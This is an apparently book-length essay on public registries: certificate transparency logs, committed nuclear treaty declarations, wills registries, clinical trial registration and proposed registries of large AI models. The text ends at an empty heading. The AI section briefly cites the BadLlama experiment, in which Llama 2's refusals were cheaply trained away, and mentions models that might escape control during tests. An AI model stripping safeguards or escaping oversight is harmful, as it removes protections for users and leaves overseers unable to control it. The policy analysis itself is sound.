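A certificate has to name the website it is for, so the logs publish every name. Many organisations had given computers names such as "topsecret.example.com" without expecting strangers to read them. An attacker can now search the logs for names that suggest which software a company runs. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* lists arguments for and against redacting names. It mentions manufacturers who put the location of a camera or sensor into its certificate, and competitors who might spot a new product before its release. Mozilla replied that the camera makers' argument assumes such devices will use publicly trusted certificates at all.

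By April 2014, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the standards, had a proposal to solve this by letting owners hide part of the name. Messeri's *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis* lists the methods its working group tried. One replaced the hidden part with a question mark. Another replaced it with a hash, which is open to the guessing attack because a mail server has few likely names. Adding a random value doesn't help if the value is in the precertificate, where every guesser can read it. An attacker could find an eight-digit customer number, for example, by computing at most 100 million hashes, which takes seconds.

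Putting the random value only in the final certificate hides the name, as *r* does in a commitment, but it also hides the name from the domain's owner. If she sees an entry for a hidden name under example.com and did not order the certificate, she cannot tell which of her computers somebody is trying to impersonate. Hall (2017), in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, calls this the problem of "recourse".

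Stradling and Messeri (2017), in *CT Domain Label Redaction*, defended hiding part of a domain name by arguing that the registered domain, example.com, matters most when people look for suspect certificates. This is a fair point, because the domain's owner would at least see that something was wrong. But she would depend on the certificate authority to tell her what it had issued, and the logs exist because authorities are not always reliable. Sleevi (2016), in *Name Redaction*, announced that Chrome would not recognise hidden names, which largely decided the question. The draft expired in July 2017. Several certificate authorities tried to revive it that November, but this evidently did not change Chrome's policy.

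Owners can still use a wildcard certificate, which covers everything under example.com without listing the individual names. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) warns that many computers then share one key pair, so a thief who steals the private key from one can impersonate the others.

A name recorded in a log stays public after its certificate expires. *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) reports that the contents of retired logs are available from the Internet Archive. Registries of wills can delete an entry that should not have been there, but a log designed to show that nothing has been removed cannot delete one without breaking its own proofs.

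#### The system now

Logging is close to compulsory. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate, but it only recommends logging the final certificate. Two weeks before that requirement took effect, DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging, according to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*.

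One monitoring company's database of all the logs takes up 51 terabytes, according to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*. Operators are moving to a simpler "static" design, and in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) set out the certificate authority Let's Encrypt's plan to shut down its logs of the original type in February 2026. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* puts the cost of running the first static log at about $10,000 a year, which is low enough for small organisations to take part. Having more independent operators also improves security by making collusion harder.

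The next step may be to merge the certificate and the log. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's, so a certificate with several of them becomes unwieldy. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate with the public logging built in, which in some cases needs no signatures.

### Declaring warheads without revealing them

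Disarmament talks can stall over who reveals what first. The United States has wanted North Korea to begin by declaring all its nuclear sites and weapons. For North Korea, this would mean handing over a list of targets that an attacker could still use if the talks collapsed.

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed that North Korea commit to the whole declaration at the start and reveal it one site at a time. North Korean diplomats would bring a single hash, perhaps 256 bits on a piece of paper, to the first meeting.

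The hash is the root of a tree laid over a map of North Korea. The map is a rectangle around the country with grid lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points, each with its own place in the tree. North Korea is expected to declare some 100 to 200 sites. At those points the tree holds a commitment to information about the site, and everywhere else it holds a commitment to "nothing here". North Korea can therefore prove that a place is not on its list, which an ordinary log does not allow. A proof for one point takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes with 256-bit hashes. The empty points also need random values, because otherwise their hashes would all be alike and each proof would show whether the neighbouring point was empty.

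The entry for a site has two levels. The first contains a random number from North Korea, another from the inspectors, and the site's type, coordinates and status. The inspectors' number shows that North Korea prepared the entry after receiving that number. The first level also contains a hash of the second, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea can reveal the first level during the talks and keep the second secret until shortly before an inspection. The second level needs its own secret random number because the number of warheads at a site is easy to guess.

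If American satellites notice something suspicious at a place that North Korea has not yet revealed, the United States can send the coordinates and ask North Korea to reveal any entry for that point. If the site is in the declaration, both sides wait for a later inspection. If it isn't, a special inspection is needed to find out what is going on there. The paper argues that this risk gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start. It does not discuss a drawback for the United States, which is that each question reveals to North Korea what American intelligence has seen.

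Later proposals extend the idea. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "Warhead Passport" that tracks individual weapons and lets a country prove it is keeping to a treaty's terms without disclosing the underlying data. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) suggests a version that needs no treaty partner. A country commits to a limit on its deployed missiles, public random numbers select some of its silos, and satellite images show whether those silos are empty.

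A commitment fixes what somebody declared, but it can't show whether the declaration was true. A forged will still has a valid hash, and a log will accept a false certificate from a recognised authority as readily as a genuine one. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged a similar limit with dates. Their stamp shows that a document existed by the stamped date, but the author may have written it years earlier.

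Inspections have to establish whether North Korea's declaration is true, and it matters who chooses the sites. Suppose the country declares 150 sites and gives false inventories for ten. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have about a 77 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If North Korea chooses the order, as it may prefer to, it can leave those ten until last. Random selection also cannot reach a site that North Korea did not declare. The tree holds a valid commitment that nothing is at that location, and the proof will always verify. Somebody has to find the site by other means and then inspect it.

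## Missing, outdated and false entries

If a son searches a wills registry after his father's death and finds no entry, either the father made no will or he made one that nobody registered. The search result doesn't show which, but it makes it less likely that he made a will. How much less likely depends largely on coverage, the share of wills that have an entry.

### What "no entry" proves

As an illustration, suppose that 30 per cent of people make a will and that 60 per cent of those wills are registered. Of 1,000 people who have died, 300 made a will and 180 of them have an entry. A search finds nothing for the other 820, of whom 120 made a will without registering it. An empty search therefore lowers the chance that a will exists from 30 per cent to about 15 per cent, but a relative still has good reason to telephone the dead person's old solicitors.

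If coverage is 95 per cent, only 15 of the 300 wills are unregistered. A search finds nothing for 715 people, of whom 15, or about 2 per cent, left a will. Many families would accept that risk when settling a small estate.

In general, if *p* is the share of people who made a will and *c* is the coverage, then

*P*(will | no entry) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

The fraction is the share of people with an unregistered will divided by the share with no entry, which is 0.12/0.82 in the first example.

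For people who die in England, 30 per cent is probably too low. The Law Commission's *Wills Law Reform* (2025), an assessment of its latest proposals, cites an estimate by the National Wills Register, which has an interest in the subject, that 53 per cent of UK adults have a will, rising to 69 per cent of those aged 55 and over. A 2016 survey by the consumer group Which? found that only 37 per cent of adults had a will, but 79 per cent of those over 65 did. The two sources differ less about older people. If the figure is 69 per cent, a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no will exists.

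| Share who made a will | Chance of a will after "no entry", 60% coverage | Chance of a will after "no entry", 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 69% | 47% | 10% |

Court records don't show how many people leave wills. According to the Law Commission's *Making a Will* (2017), there were 529,655 deaths in England and Wales in 2015. The courts issued 273,557 grants of representation, 40,409 of them for estates without a will. There was no grant for the other 256,098 deaths, nearly half the total, and the number of those people who had made a will is unknown. The Commission thought that most probably had not. In a later assessment, however, it estimated that just over 370,000 people a year die with a will, far more than the roughly 233,000 whose wills led to a grant in 2015. If both figures are roughly right, about half of the people whose estates had no grant left a will that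 was never submitted to a court.

The calculation also assumes that a search finds every matching entry in the registry. If searches miss one entry in twenty because of misspelt names or wrong dates of birth, coverage of 95 per cent is effectively about 90 per cent. In the 30 per cent example, the chance that a will exists despite an empty search then doubles from 2 to 4 per cent.

A more serious difficulty is that average coverage may not apply to the person in question. If solicitors register nearly all the wills they draw up and people who write their own register almost none, the son's empty search is good evidence that there is no will if his father used solicitors for everything, but little evidence if his father distrusted them and was likely to write his own.

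Nor is coverage easy to measure, because nobody has a list of the unregistered wills. A registry could take a sample of the wills that reach the courts and check how many have an entry. But those are the wills that somebody found, and having an entry makes a will easier to find. The sample would therefore make coverage look better than it is. (Germany's match rate of 63 per cent is no substitute, since it is a share of deaths and not of wills.)

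### The argument over compulsion

Compulsory registration could raise coverage. In its 1966 working paper, the Law Commission argued that a voluntary register would leave solicitors searching and advertising much as before. Even if they found an entry, they could not be sure that the latest registered will was the testator's last. The Commission therefore raised the idea of a rule that would invalidate any will made after a set date unless it was registered within about two months.

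Such a rule would make a "no entry" result more useful, but it wouldn't help anyone find a lost will. The father's unregistered will might still be in a drawer, but it would have no legal effect. The son could stop looking, but his father's wishes would still be lost.

Even then, an empty search would not be conclusive. Wills made before the set date would remain valid, so the register would be of little use at first. The Commission also thought it wrong to refuse to recognise wills that were valid under foreign law, so the family of someone who had lived abroad would still have to search. It expected to keep the privileges that let soldiers and sailors make informal wills. Someone who made a will a few weeks before dying could hardly be expected to have registered it, so the Commission suggested accepting such wills for about two months after the death. This would tend to hold up every estate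 for that long, in case a late will arrived.

The obvious objection was that the rule would invalidate the wills of honest people who wrote their own. Nearly a quarter of the wills going through the courts at the time were home-made, and more than three-quarters of those were on printed forms. The Commission proposed printing a warning on the forms, but admitted that shops might keep selling old stock for years. It still hoped that the rule would soon invalidate fewer wills than families were then overlooking, though it had no figures for either.

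Its own evidence on witnesses gives some reason for doubt. English law requires two witnesses to be present together when the testator signs or acknowledges the signature. In the year from September 1961, people submitted about 9,600 wills to the London registry without a lawyer, and officials refused 52. In 31 of these, the only mistake was that the testator had gone to each witness separately. That is a low failure rate, but all 52 testators had tried to get two witnesses and still made a mistake. Registration would be a further step, days or weeks after the signing, and nobody would notice that a testator had forgotten it until it was too late.

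The proposal also treated lawyers more leniently than the public. A solicitor who forgot to register a client's will could submit it after the death, swear that the omission was an oversight and pay the costs. A testator who forgot would get no such relief. The courts could extend the time only if registration had become impossible through no fault of the testator, for example because he had fallen into a coma.

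The Basel Convention avoids this harshness. It relies on notaries' duty to register wills, and registration does not affect a will's validity, though some wills will have no entry. That seems the better approach in a country where most testators use a notary. But England has no equivalent profession that handles most wills, and anyone there may draft wills for a living.

#### The Law Commission since 2017

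By 2017 the Law Commission had moved away from a compulsory register of wills and provisionally proposed leaving the voluntary arrangements alone. Its *Making a will* (2025), a statistical summary of the responses, reports that 67 of the 105 people and organisations that answered this question agreed, 27 disagreed and 11 had other views. The Commission says that it does not decide by counting responses. The count is also a poor guide to what families want, since respondents to the consultation included judges, academics, law firms and charities, and someone whose father's will has disappeared may not know that it ever existed.

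The final report, published in May 2025, did not propose compulsory registration either. LexisNexis' *Modernising wills* (2025), a briefing for lawyers, says that many may regard this as a missed chance.

The Law Commission's report recommended allowing electronic wills, but the Commission rejected compulsory registration for them. They might have been a natural place to start registration, because software could send an entry to a register at the moment of signing. *Modernising Wills Law*, the Commission's summary of the report, sets out an extra requirement that the testator of an electronic will use a reliable system that links each signature to the person who made it, distinguishes the will from any copies and protects it from unauthorised alteration or destruction. According to Withers' *Modernising Wills* (2025), a law firm's account of the report, the Commission rejected compulsory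 registration because there are other ways to secure an authoritative version, such as public-key cryptography, blockchain or an electronic archive.

This is a good way to establish which file is the real will, but someone has to find the file first. A digital signature lets the son check a will he has been given, and an archive can keep it safe for fifty years, but neither tells him that his father made a will or which archive to ask. The problem may get worse. Patterson (2026), in *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, reports the Commission's view that keeping a will on a home computer or in a personal cloud account should not be enough to prove which file is the will. More wills would then presumably be held by specialist companies, where relatives clearing out a desk would not find them.

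Another of the Commission's recommendations would make it harder to introduce compulsory registration later. At present, a will that breaks the rules on signing and witnesses is void, however clear the testator's wishes. The Commission wants courts to be able to give effect to such a will, and even to a video or sound recording, if they are satisfied that it shows what the person still wanted at death. It expects home-made wills to benefit most. If registration were compulsory, courts with this power would probably be asked to give effect to unregistered wills too. Doing so would meet the main objection to the 1966 scheme, but it would also make the absence of an entry weaker evidence that there was no effective will.

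None of this is law yet. The government welcomed the report on the day it was published, according to the *Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will* (2025), and its agreement with the Commission provides for a full response within a year. In late June 2026, Patterson found no full response, no bill before Parliament and no date for the change.

### Entries that were once correct

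Compulsory registration can't keep a register of wills up to date, because a will may lose its effect through something that nobody reports. The Council of Europe acknowledges this in its explanatory report. If a testator revokes a registered will in a new handwritten one, leaves the new will with a notary informally and objects to its registration, the register will keep listing the first will but not its replacement.

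The drafters called such gaps inevitable. They could have closed this one by requiring every revocation to take the same form as the will it revokes, but that would have interfered with national law and made it harder for people to change their minds.

In England, marriage or civil partnership can have the same effect because it automatically revokes an earlier will. Evidence the Law Commission received suggests that most people don't know this. Suppose a widow registers a will in favour of her children and remarries ten years later. The entry still describes the document and its location accurately, but the will has been revoked. Her children may find the entry, obtain the will and only then learn that most of the estate goes to her new husband. The Commission recommends abolishing the rule, partly because some people marry vulnerable testators for their money.

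A marriage leaves an official record, unlike a handwritten note. As long as marriage revokes a will, a register could compare its entries with marriage records and write to the testators affected. The letter would be more useful than correcting the entry, because the testator could still make a new will.

An inquirer should therefore treat an entry as evidence that someone made a particular will, then check whether anything later revoked or replaced it. The custodian may know of a later will. If not, the family must make the same inquiries as people who found no entry.

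### Entries that were never true

An entry can also be false from the start. A nephew might forge his aunt's will and register it while she is alive, hoping that the entry will make it look genuine. Under the Law Commission's 1966 proposal, she could discover the entry by searching for her own name, but only if she thought to search. The proposed entry also included a specimen of the testator's signature, which a court could compare with the signature on the will. The comparison would help only if the aunt had supplied the specimen herself.

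The two-month deadline would have done more against forgery, although the working paper did not argue for it on that ground. Without a deadline, someone can forge a will after a death and backdate it by ten years. The deadline would make the forger explain why there was no entry from that time. The forger could avoid this by dating the will a few weeks before the death, when the rule for late wills would apply, but a sudden change of mind at that point invites suspicion. The protection matters because, according to the Commission's 2025 summary, forgers are most often relatives, friends or carers, who know what a plausible will would contain.

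Registry staff may also copy a date wrongly or miss an entry in a search. The 1966 paper suggested covering the resulting losses from an indemnity fund built up from the fees. The fund would compensate a beneficiary who could prove the mistake, usually because the will had since been found.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Johnson, a legal academic who responded to the Law Commission's later consultation, notes that there is little academic commentary on modernising will-making in England and Wales. There is much better evidence from medicine about what happens when a register depends on people to file.

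A clinical trial's entry in a public register records that the trial exists, who is running it and what it will measure, including the primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment. The researchers keep the patients' data. If they file the entry before enrolling the first patient, outsiders can later check whether they published anything and whether they reported the outcome they had chosen. Without entries, a company could run six trials of a drug, publish the two that went well and leave doctors unaware of the other four.

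#### No registration, no publication

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors from leading journals, announced in 2004 that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials. From July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and those with trials already under way had until September. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that entries in the main American register rose by 73 per cent in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Researchers need publications for their careers, so the threat worked quickly and the editors needed no legal powers.

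Requiring registration as a condition of publication did not work everywhere. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 published trials in three medical specialties. Researchers had registered only 147 of them before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome, and had not registered 89 at all. Researchers whose paper is rejected by one journal can submit it to another, so an unregistered trial can still be published if any journal fails to enforce the rule.

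#### The American law of 2007

The journals' rule also doesn't affect researchers who don't want to publish. A US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, addressed this by requiring results as well as registration. It covers most trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, except those at the earliest stage of testing. The people responsible must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and must normally post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, and government funders can withhold grants. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

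In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial in the register that was due to report under these rules by September 2019. Of the 4,209 trials, 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and nobody had paid a fine. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry and government, and nearly twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. These differences suggest that much of the failure came from organisations with no staff for the paperwork, and only part from deliberate concealment.

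The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law was passed. Before that it had sent dozens of warning letters. These take little effort to send, and most recipients then complied, which makes the delay harder to excuse. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported in Accordance With Federal Requirements* found that about half had missed the deadline or posted nothing, and that the NIH had kept funding new work by researchers who had not reported.

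Researchers could calculate the 2020 figures only because the trials had entries, so the figures do not by themselves show that registration failed. The register showed who was responsible for each trial and when the results were due, so outsiders could list the late ones by name, but no comparable list exists for unregistered trials.

#### Fewer successes

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at whether registration changed the results researchers reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published later.

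None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, and all the later ones had. The likely explanation is that researchers without a registered primary outcome could look through their data and emphasize whichever result came out best. In support of this, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease, and researchers free to choose their outcome afterwards might have presented many of these trials as successes.

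The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall from 57 to 8 per cent, because the registered trials were also the later ones. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which left less for a new drug to add. The paper ruled out two other explanations, since the use of placebos had not changed and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. The fall is large enough that registration probably accounts for some of it, but nobody can say how much.

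#### Switched outcomes

A registered outcome restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published paper. The COMPare project did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in late 2015. The team took each trial's planned outcomes from its original protocol if that was public, and from the register entry if not. Whenever a paper omitted some of these outcomes or added new ones without explanation, the team wrote to the journal.

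*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that 58 of the 67 trials needed a letter correcting their reported outcomes. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 per cent of their primary outcomes and 55 per cent of their secondary ones, and added about five outcomes each without declaring them as new. The five journals published 23 of the 58 letters, typically after more than three months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

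Some editors objected to the method, and not every discrepancy was serious. An undeclared extra outcome may be harmless, and researchers sometimes have a good reason to change a plan. But they can state the reason in the paper for readers to judge, and these journals had already agreed to reporting standards that required them to do so. The journals refused unregistered trials but often failed to check registered ones against their entries, so the registration rule was much easier to satisfy than it looked.

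### What each kind of enforcement can detect

Invalidity, fines, refusals and audits differ in severity, but a more useful comparison is how each brings a missing entry to light.

| Means of enforcement | How a missing entry comes to light | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidity | Someone tries to use an unregistered document | Documents that the holder would rather nobody used |
| Refusal by third parties | Someone brings an unregistered item to a journal, lender or browser that checks | Items that nobody brings, or that go to someone who doesn't check |
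| Fines | An official notices a missed deadline or receives a complaint | Items that the official has never heard of |
| Audits against independent records | A record kept for another purpose mentions an item without an entry | Items that left no other record |

Rules that make unregistered documents invalid, or require them to be refused, are easy to enforce because nobody has to search for the documents. The holder presents one, and a clerk or a piece of software checks for an entry. But these rules only work if the holder wants the document to take effect. A bank files a notice because it wants its claim on a shop's stock to hold against other creditors, and a website's owner wants browsers to accept its certificate. In both cases, whoever fails to register bears the loss. If an unregistered will is void, the loss falls on a beneficiary who may never have heard of it, while the person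 holding it may be a son who gains if there is no valid will.

Refusal fails in the same way against a company that wants to hide a disappointing trial, or an AI developer that leaves a bad test result unpublished. Only a duty backed by a penalty can make someone disclose a result they want to hide, and the official who enforces it must know that there is something to report. The official can learn this from the registry entry if the trial was registered, but otherwise needs another source.

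In most countries an ethics committee normally has to approve a clinical trial before it begins. A registry that receives the committees' lists of approved trials can find those without an entry, including trials that the researchers later abandoned or never published. Since 2022 Britain's Health Research Authority has arranged the registration of new drug trials itself as part of approval, which largely removes the need to compare lists for them. This looks like the best available method, because researchers can't forget to register a trial or wait for the results before deciding whether to register it.

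An inspector could check for unregistered wills prepared by professionals by comparing the register's entries with a notary's list of deeds or a law firm's invoices for drafting wills, without reading the wills themselves. A will that someone wrote alone leaves no such record, so no audit can show how many of these the register lacks. The register can still give testators an easy way to file and remind them to do it.

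Comparing lists shows only that an entry exists, so it misses errors such as a vague or altered primary outcome for a trial or the wrong date for a will. Somebody has to compare the entry with the document to catch these. The COMPare team could do that because anyone can read published trials, but only the custodian or an inspector with a right of access can check an entry against a sealed will or an unpublished test report.

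## Registries of AI models

A company that trains a large AI model keeps it on its own computers and would normally be the one to report it to a registry, as a Dutch notary keeps a will and registers it. Unlike the notary, who gains nothing by hiding a will, the company may gain a good deal by hiding a model or its faults. The European Union and China already have partial registers of this kind, but the fuller designs are still proposals.

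### What stays with the developer

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was an early and influential proposal, published a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Developers would describe their largest models to a government office in confidence, without handing over the models or their training data.

The weights are the most sensitive item, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying for its training. A thief can also remove the safeguards. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the BadLlama experiment, in which researchers cheaply trained Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer can fix a fault or cut off a user if people can reach the model only through its servers, but it can't do either with a stolen copy.

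Developers guard their training data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. They are also wary of describing where it came from, since it can include copyrighted works and private information, and a detailed list would help anyone who wanted to sue. The source code and precise design would help a competitor or a less careful group build a similar model, and the addresses of the data centres would help a saboteur.

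### What the proposals would record

Under the 2023 proposal, each country would set a threshold slightly above GPT-4. Developers of models above it would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and deploying or using such a model without registration would be unlawful.

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned this into a detailed design. As an example, they suggest requiring an entry for any model that was trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (small units of data, such as words), or that has at least 10¹² active parameters (the weights it uses at any one time). For models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, 10²³ operations would be enough.

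| Subject | What the developer reports | What it keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Most financial details and client lists |
| Model | Family and version names, market status, purpose in plain language | The weights |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, data or code | The code itself, unless published |
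| Size | Total parameters, to within 10 per cent, and average active parameters | |
| Computing | Operations used in all training, to within 10 per cent; total hardware capacity | Locations of data centres |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 per cent, and types chosen from a list | The data, its sources and its copyright status |
| Design | General type, number and kinds of layers, important innovations | Precise configuration |
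| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | |
| Tests | Methods, results and risks found | |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches after release, and what makes it act | |

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Those that failed to comply would pay a share of their annual turnover or a fixed daily fine.

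The main pressure to register would come from customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as some American employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. The fines are a backup. Only approved officials would see most of the registry. The public would get a hit/no-hit search page that shows only whether a particular developer has registered a particular model.

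Customers need to check only models above the thresholds. If a search finds no entry, either the developer has broken the law or the model is too small to need one. The customer can't tell which, because the model's size and computing are confidential. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to promise large clients in their contracts that a model is registered or exempt. That may be enough for a bank with its own lawyers. For everyone else, a simpler solution would be a statement from the registry that the model falls below the thresholds.

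In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests that customers' software might check a model's registration every time it sends the model a request. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model almost at once. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It would work less well for a model with published weights, since anyone willing to break the law could keep running a copy.

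### More than metadata

The names, market status and contact details on the 2024 form let an official identify a model and reach its developer. The form requires a unique name for each version but no hash of the weights, so an entry is not tied to a particular file and cannot be used to check that the developer has handed over the right model.

Many of the remaining fields describe the model itself. The figures for parameters, computing and data resemble the size of a loan, which American law leaves out of its public register of secured loans. McKernon and colleagues list these figures among the details that could help competitors or encourage developers to race each other. The fields on security and tests reveal more. An account of how a company protects its weights would help someone planning to steal them. Developers would also summarise successful attempts to get round a model's safety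 measures and, where possible, give access to the result of each individual test, so the registry would hold a good part of the test report.

An heir only wants to find a document, but officials want to know what companies are building, and they would learn little about that from a list of names and addresses. Hadfield's main complaint is that governments know little beyond what companies choose to disclose.

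This is a good argument for letting officials read a security plan or a test report, but a much weaker one for putting copies from every leading developer into the same database. The entry could record that a report exists, its date and who has it, along with a commitment to its text, and officials could read the report at the developer's office. The case for storing size and computing figures centrally is better, because officials need them to apply the thresholds. But a broad band would usually be enough, and would reveal less than a figure accurate to 10 per cent.

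### What counts as one model

A hash identifies one exact file, which is too strict a test for models. Compressing a model by storing each weight less precisely gives it a new hash, though the model may behave almost as before. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, also changes the hash, and it can change a model's behaviour a great deal at little cost. In either case, a registry check would show only that the new hash is not on record.

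A company can sell one model as two products. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If the safeguards are separate software around the weights, both products have the same hash, and a registry entry with only that hash would omit the difference that matters most to a regulator.

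#### Signing a model

A large model usually consists of many files, so developers who sign their models sign a list of the files' hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has a specification for this. A user who downloads the model can check that no file is missing or altered.

The signature does not help customers who use a model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers, because they never receive the files. Hadfield notes that even an auditor who tests a model through an API cannot easily tell whether the developer changed it afterwards, or which model handled a particular request. A registration check at every request therefore confirms only that a model of that name is registered. Someone would have to inspect the servers to establish that it produced the answer.

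#### Families of models

Registering every version of a model separately would produce many entries. GPT-3 began as eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and by 2024 at least fifty could be called GPT-3. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose registering families of models, as the FDA lets a company register different strengths of the same medicine together. The developer would give full details of the most capable versions and only the names of the others. A new version would need full details if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20 per cent in size, computing, training data or certain dangerous capabilities. A version released more than two years after the family's registration would start a new family.

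Companies would be tempted to put everything they make into one family. To discourage this, all members would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one.

The 20 per cent rule has a loophole if each new version becomes the benchmark for the next. Four successive increases of 19 per cent double a model's size, and none of them requires full details. Measuring from the last full entry would be better.

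A more serious weakness is that size, computing and data reveal little about fine-tuning or safeguards. Mythos matches Fable on all three, so it would appear in a registry only as another name in the family unless a test of dangerous capabilities distinguished it. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that no reliable tests of this kind existed yet. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have a similar weakness, because they normally treat a modified general-purpose model as new only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

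An entry with two levels would handle these cases better. The upper level would identify a set of weights by its signed list of hashes and name the model it came from, if any. The lower level would describe each product that uses those weights, including its safeguards and who may buy it. Fable and Mythos would share an upper level and have separate lower ones. A compressed copy would have its own upper level naming its parent. The person who made the copy would have to supply that name, because nobody can work it out from the hashes.

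### When a developer should register

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Under the 2024 proposal, OpenAI would not have had to register it. The registry would list the models that passed but omit the one that failed, the same distortion that clinical trial registers were meant to correct.

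McKernon and colleagues had practical reasons for choosing release as the trigger for registration. Earlier in development, a company cannot reliably report what the model can do or how much computing its fine-tuning will take. Developers also experiment with many models they never release. And release exposes a model to far more people who might misuse it. But they acknowledge that a model can cause harm before release if it leaks or escapes control during tests, and that governments should eventually look at development too. The report's own comparisons support earlier registration, since the FDA requires it before clinical trials of a new drug and the Environmental Protection Agency before anyone manufactures a pesticide.

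*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. The state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

| Trigger | What the registry can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Who is training a model, and the planned computing | What the model will be able to do |
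| First internal use | Early test results, and what the company uses the model for | Models that the company trains but never uses |
| Public release | A settled description, including the safeguards | Models that the company shelves or keeps for itself |

A registry could collect information at several stages. At the start of training, the developer could file its name, a contact and roughly how much computing power it plans to use. It would add to the entry before using the model internally and again before releasing it. The first filing would take a few minutes, and companies already have to plan large training runs well in advance. If the developer added nothing for a year, officials would know to ask what had happened to the model.

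"Internal use" would need a definition, because a researcher asking a model test questions is doing something quite different from a company using the model to write its software. A workable rule might require an update before the model first acts outside an isolated test environment. The 2023 proposal could already cover some internal use, since it would forbid both developers and their customers to use unregistered models. Hadfield's 2026 paper leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check that the model is registered.

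Another approach is to regulate companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that "the AI model" is a poor basic unit for regulation, and that rules for firms could cover all the models they develop, including internal ones. This would avoid many disputes about whether a version is new. It should work well for a few famous developers, but officials would still need a threshold for deciding when an unknown company must register.

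Any fixed computing threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computing becomes cheaper, the threshold covers more companies, including smaller ones, some of which may struggle to comply. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, which McKernon and colleagues report has been halving every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 could be matched two years later by one that needed between a sixth and an eighth as many, which would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ and need no entry in the registry.

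A developer could also fail to report a training run. Cloud companies' bills could be used to find unreported runs, as ethics committees' lists are used to find unregistered clinical trials, but only for developers that rent their computers.

### The law so far

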